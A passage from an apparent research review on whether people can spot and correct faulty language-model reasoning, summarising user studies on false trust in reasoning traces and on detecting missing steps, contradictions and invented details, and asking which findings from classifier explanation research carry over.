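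The ten dimensions contributed more than the feedback did. Without feedback, they raised accuracy over ten random directions by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Feedback helped less as the model saw more choices. Kulesza and colleagues' email sorter similarly gained little from word edits once people had labelled many messages. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't compare the feedback with extra choices made in the same amount of time.

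### Can people tell when written reasoning is wrong?

People can correct a faulty step only if they suspect it is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems that most of them couldn't solve, from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

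| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance only of right answers, and false trust was highest without any explanation. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion better describes the effect of the one-sided argument. Showing arguments for and against the answer gave the best results, but each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

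The trace reduced the share of right answers that people rejected from 39.6% to 25.0%, so they would have made fewer needless corrections. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which would have gone uncorrected. People who found the trace helpful judged fewer answers correctly (55.8%) than people who didn't (66.7%).

Palod and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the full trace. A user who corrects a summary is editing text that the model didn't use to produce its answer. The edit can still help if the system gives it back to the model as a new prompt.

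*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) looked at which kinds of error people notice. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning intact, removed a necessary step, or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They also made it sound hesitant, neutral or confident. Workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

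| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. They were also the most common fault the researchers found in the reasoning of six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. People would therefore mainly correct what a model wrote and often miss the steps it left out. A confident tone also made errors harder to notice, as workers reported errors in 40.5% of confident chains and 50.4% of hesitant ones. Workers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who saw intact reasoning.

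False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains contain a contradiction and the rest are sound. At these rates, people would report errors in 69 of the faulty chains and about 140 of the sound ones, so two-thirds of their corrections would change sound reasoning.

Workers who agreed with a verdict were also less likely to report an error in the reasoning. This correlation doesn't show that agreement made them less careful. If agreement does have that effect, people would be least likely to make corrections when the answer is right for the wrong reasons, which is when XIL most depends on them.

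Neither study tested a full correction loop. The participants judged answers or reasoning but didn't correct them, and no model learned from their judgements. Saying that a chain of reasoning contains an error is easier than finding the faulty step and writing a better one, so the rate of useful corrections would probably be lower than these detection rates.

### What carries over from classifiers

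A language model's explanation can also be plausible without being faithful, because the model can reach its answer without using the reasoning it writes. Training image models to produce better maps often changed the maps more than the behaviour. Similarly, training a language model to write steps that readers approve of could improve the steps without making the model use them. None of the studies with human participants tested this. CH-Wang and colleagues evaluated their retrained model's responses, but not whether its reasoning had changed.

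Annotation time seems to follow the same pattern with language models. Giving reasons adds little time when the label already requires careful reading, as it did for CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators.

The large accuracy gains on images with planted squares can't be assumed to carry over to language models, because none of these language-model studies corrected a known shortcut and measured the result on a shifted test set. A shortcut such as the order of the answer options may not appear in the model's reasoning, in which case a person can't mark it there. Developers could still create counterexamples by shuffling the options, but someone would have to suspect the shortcut first.

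The findings on trust in classifiers are also hard to apply to language models. Some people expected a classifier to learn from its mistakes when it couldn't. A chatbot could encourage this belief more strongly, because its reply improves as soon as someone corrects it, even though the trained model hasn't changed. Schröppel found similar trust in both groups, but everyone in the study could correct the model, so the comparison doesn't show how correcting the model affects trust.
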